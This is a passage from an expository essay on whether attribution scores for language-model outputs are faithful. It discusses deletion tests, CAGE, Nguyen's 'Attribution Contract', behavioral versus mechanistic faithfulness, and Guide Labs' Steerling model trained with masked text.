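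The deletion tests are better evidence. They replace the prompt's sentences in order of their scores and measure how fast the probability of the original output falls. CAGE beat row attribution in all 80 main comparisons. The average improvement was 16% on arithmetic problems and 11% on two other datasets, but some leads were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185.

These tests replace sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, and so do two of the five saliency methods. This is the circularity described earlier, but it can't explain CAGE's lead, because both versions start from the same raw scores. Which output the test measures matters more. If it measures the probability of the whole answer, including the written reasoning, deleting the sentence about the boxes also makes "4 × 6 = 24" less likely. CAGE would then do well for finding sentences that affect the reasoning, even if the final answer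 didn't depend on that reasoning. Changing the "24" in the model's written reasoning and checking whether the final answer changes would test that dependence directly.

The same problem arises over many turns of a conversation. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) describe an airline assistant that promises a refund from the customer's travel insurance. Scoring the whole conversation at once gives most credit to a message confirming the cancellation that doesn't mention insurance. Their method scores the preceding turns, then does the same for the highest-scoring ones until it reaches the original sources. On four models, this raised the share of correct sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%.

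These figures measure whether a trace matches the route the information appears to have taken. Language models marked the correct routes, and people checked samples of them. The result is useful for finding where a claim came from, but it doesn't establish that the model would have answered differently without that source.

### Saying which question the scores answer

Row attribution and CAGE disagree about the boxes, but both can be right. One describes direct influence on the last sentence, and the other includes influence through the reasoning. Nguyen argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until someone specifies five things, which together make up an "Attribution Contract":

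- the quantity being explained, such as a logit or a log-probability
- what stays fixed
- the output being explained
- the process that generates the text
- the features that can receive a score

The choice of which tokens can receive a score causes a common mistake. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". When every earlier token can receive a score, the French words "Le chien est" get most of the credit for "noir", since they help predict what kind of word comes next. When only the prompt can receive a score, "black" scores highest. Someone looking at the first set of scores might conclude that the prompt hardly mattered, an error Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

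Nguyen measured the effect with integrated gradients on 120 general-knowledge questions. Of the total attribution, 29% went to the model's own generated tokens, 25% to the question, 10% to the system prompt and 36% to the tokens that format the chat. Barring the generated tokens from receiving attribution also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, and only a little over half of the five highest-scoring ones stayed the same. Changing the quantity being explained had a similar effect, with rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.62 between the scores for the logit, the probability and the log-probability of the same token.

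A test should follow the same specification. Nguyen's rule is to edit only the features that can receive scores, keep the fixed parts fixed, and measure the quantity that the scores explain. For a long answer, this means recalculating the probability of the original text instead of generating a new answer. The rule prevents a test from penalizing a method for not explaining something it wasn't meant to explain, but it doesn't establish whether the scores explain what we need to know. If we keep "24" in the answer and score only the prompt, a low score for the boxes is correct for the last step but misleading about the problem as a whole.

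### Predicting an edit and describing a mechanism

A score can be faithful in two senses. It is behaviorally faithful if it predicts how the output changes when someone edits the prompt, and mechanistically faithful if it describes how the model computed the output. Prompt-editing tests can provide evidence only for behavioral faithfulness.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, by the company Guide Labs, gives a precise version of the behavioral standard. It compares the observed change in a logit, Δℓ, with the change that the scores predict, Δ̂ℓ, and requires

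|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

for a chosen tolerance ξ and a specified set of edits. If we apply this to the sentiment of "not bad", the Shapley values predict that removing "bad" will raise the sentiment by 0.1. It falls by 0.6, so the error is 0.7. Leave-one-out makes no error on single deletions but is wrong by 1.4 when we remove both words. A method can therefore meet the standard for one set of edits and fail it for another, and the set has to be part of any claim that a score is faithful.

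Even perfect predictions would not show how a model computes its output. Suppose two networks give the same output for every possible prompt, but one finds the subject of a sentence with a single attention head and the other uses dozens. Every test that only edits prompts gives the same result for both. Walker and Ewetz accept this limit for CAGE, which they describe as an abstraction of how influence spreads and not a direct reading of the model's internal computation. The limit is even clearer in Tang and colleagues' airline conversations, where they used open models to trace answers written by GPT-4.1, so the scores couldn't describe what happened inside GPT-4.1.

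### Training a model for the edits that explain it

Behavioral tests also depend on the model handling edited prompts sensibly, but models that only predict the next token are rarely trained on prompts with blanks. Guide Labs proposes to solve this during training. Its definition of faithfulness has a second condition, validity, which requires the model to have been trained on the kinds of edits the explanation uses.

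Steerling, Guide Labs' 8-billion-parameter model, trains by filling in masked words. The share of masked words is chosen at random for each block of text, anywhere from none to all, so training includes text with 20% or 80% of its words masked. Guide Labs credits a 2024 method by Madsen and colleagues with doing this in fine-tuning, and extends it to all of training.

Steerling's training on masked text answers an objection to fine-tuning a model just for a test. *ICE* distinguishes whether a model would be faithful if it understood edited inputs from whether the deployed model is faithful. For Steerling these are the same question, because the deployed model is the one trained on masked text. The approach also seems practical, since Steerling's average benchmark results are within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, though this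 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking. The approach doesn't help with models that already exist.

Guide Labs computes its own input scores with integrated gradients, following a path from the mask's embedding, which serves as the baseline, to the actual word's embedding. The model was trained on both ends of this path but not on the blends in between, because each position in training contained either the mask or a word. Replacing a word with the mask is therefore a valid edit, but the gradients along the path come from unfamiliar inputs, even though the paper describes the path as a series of states the model was trained on.

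Masked training doesn't remove interactions either. Like fine-tuning on erased prompts, it may teach the model to get the plural from "two" when "movies" is missing, so masking "movies" might barely change the preference for "were". The edit would be valid and the result correct, but it would show only that the model can favor "were" without "movies", not whether it used the word when it was there.
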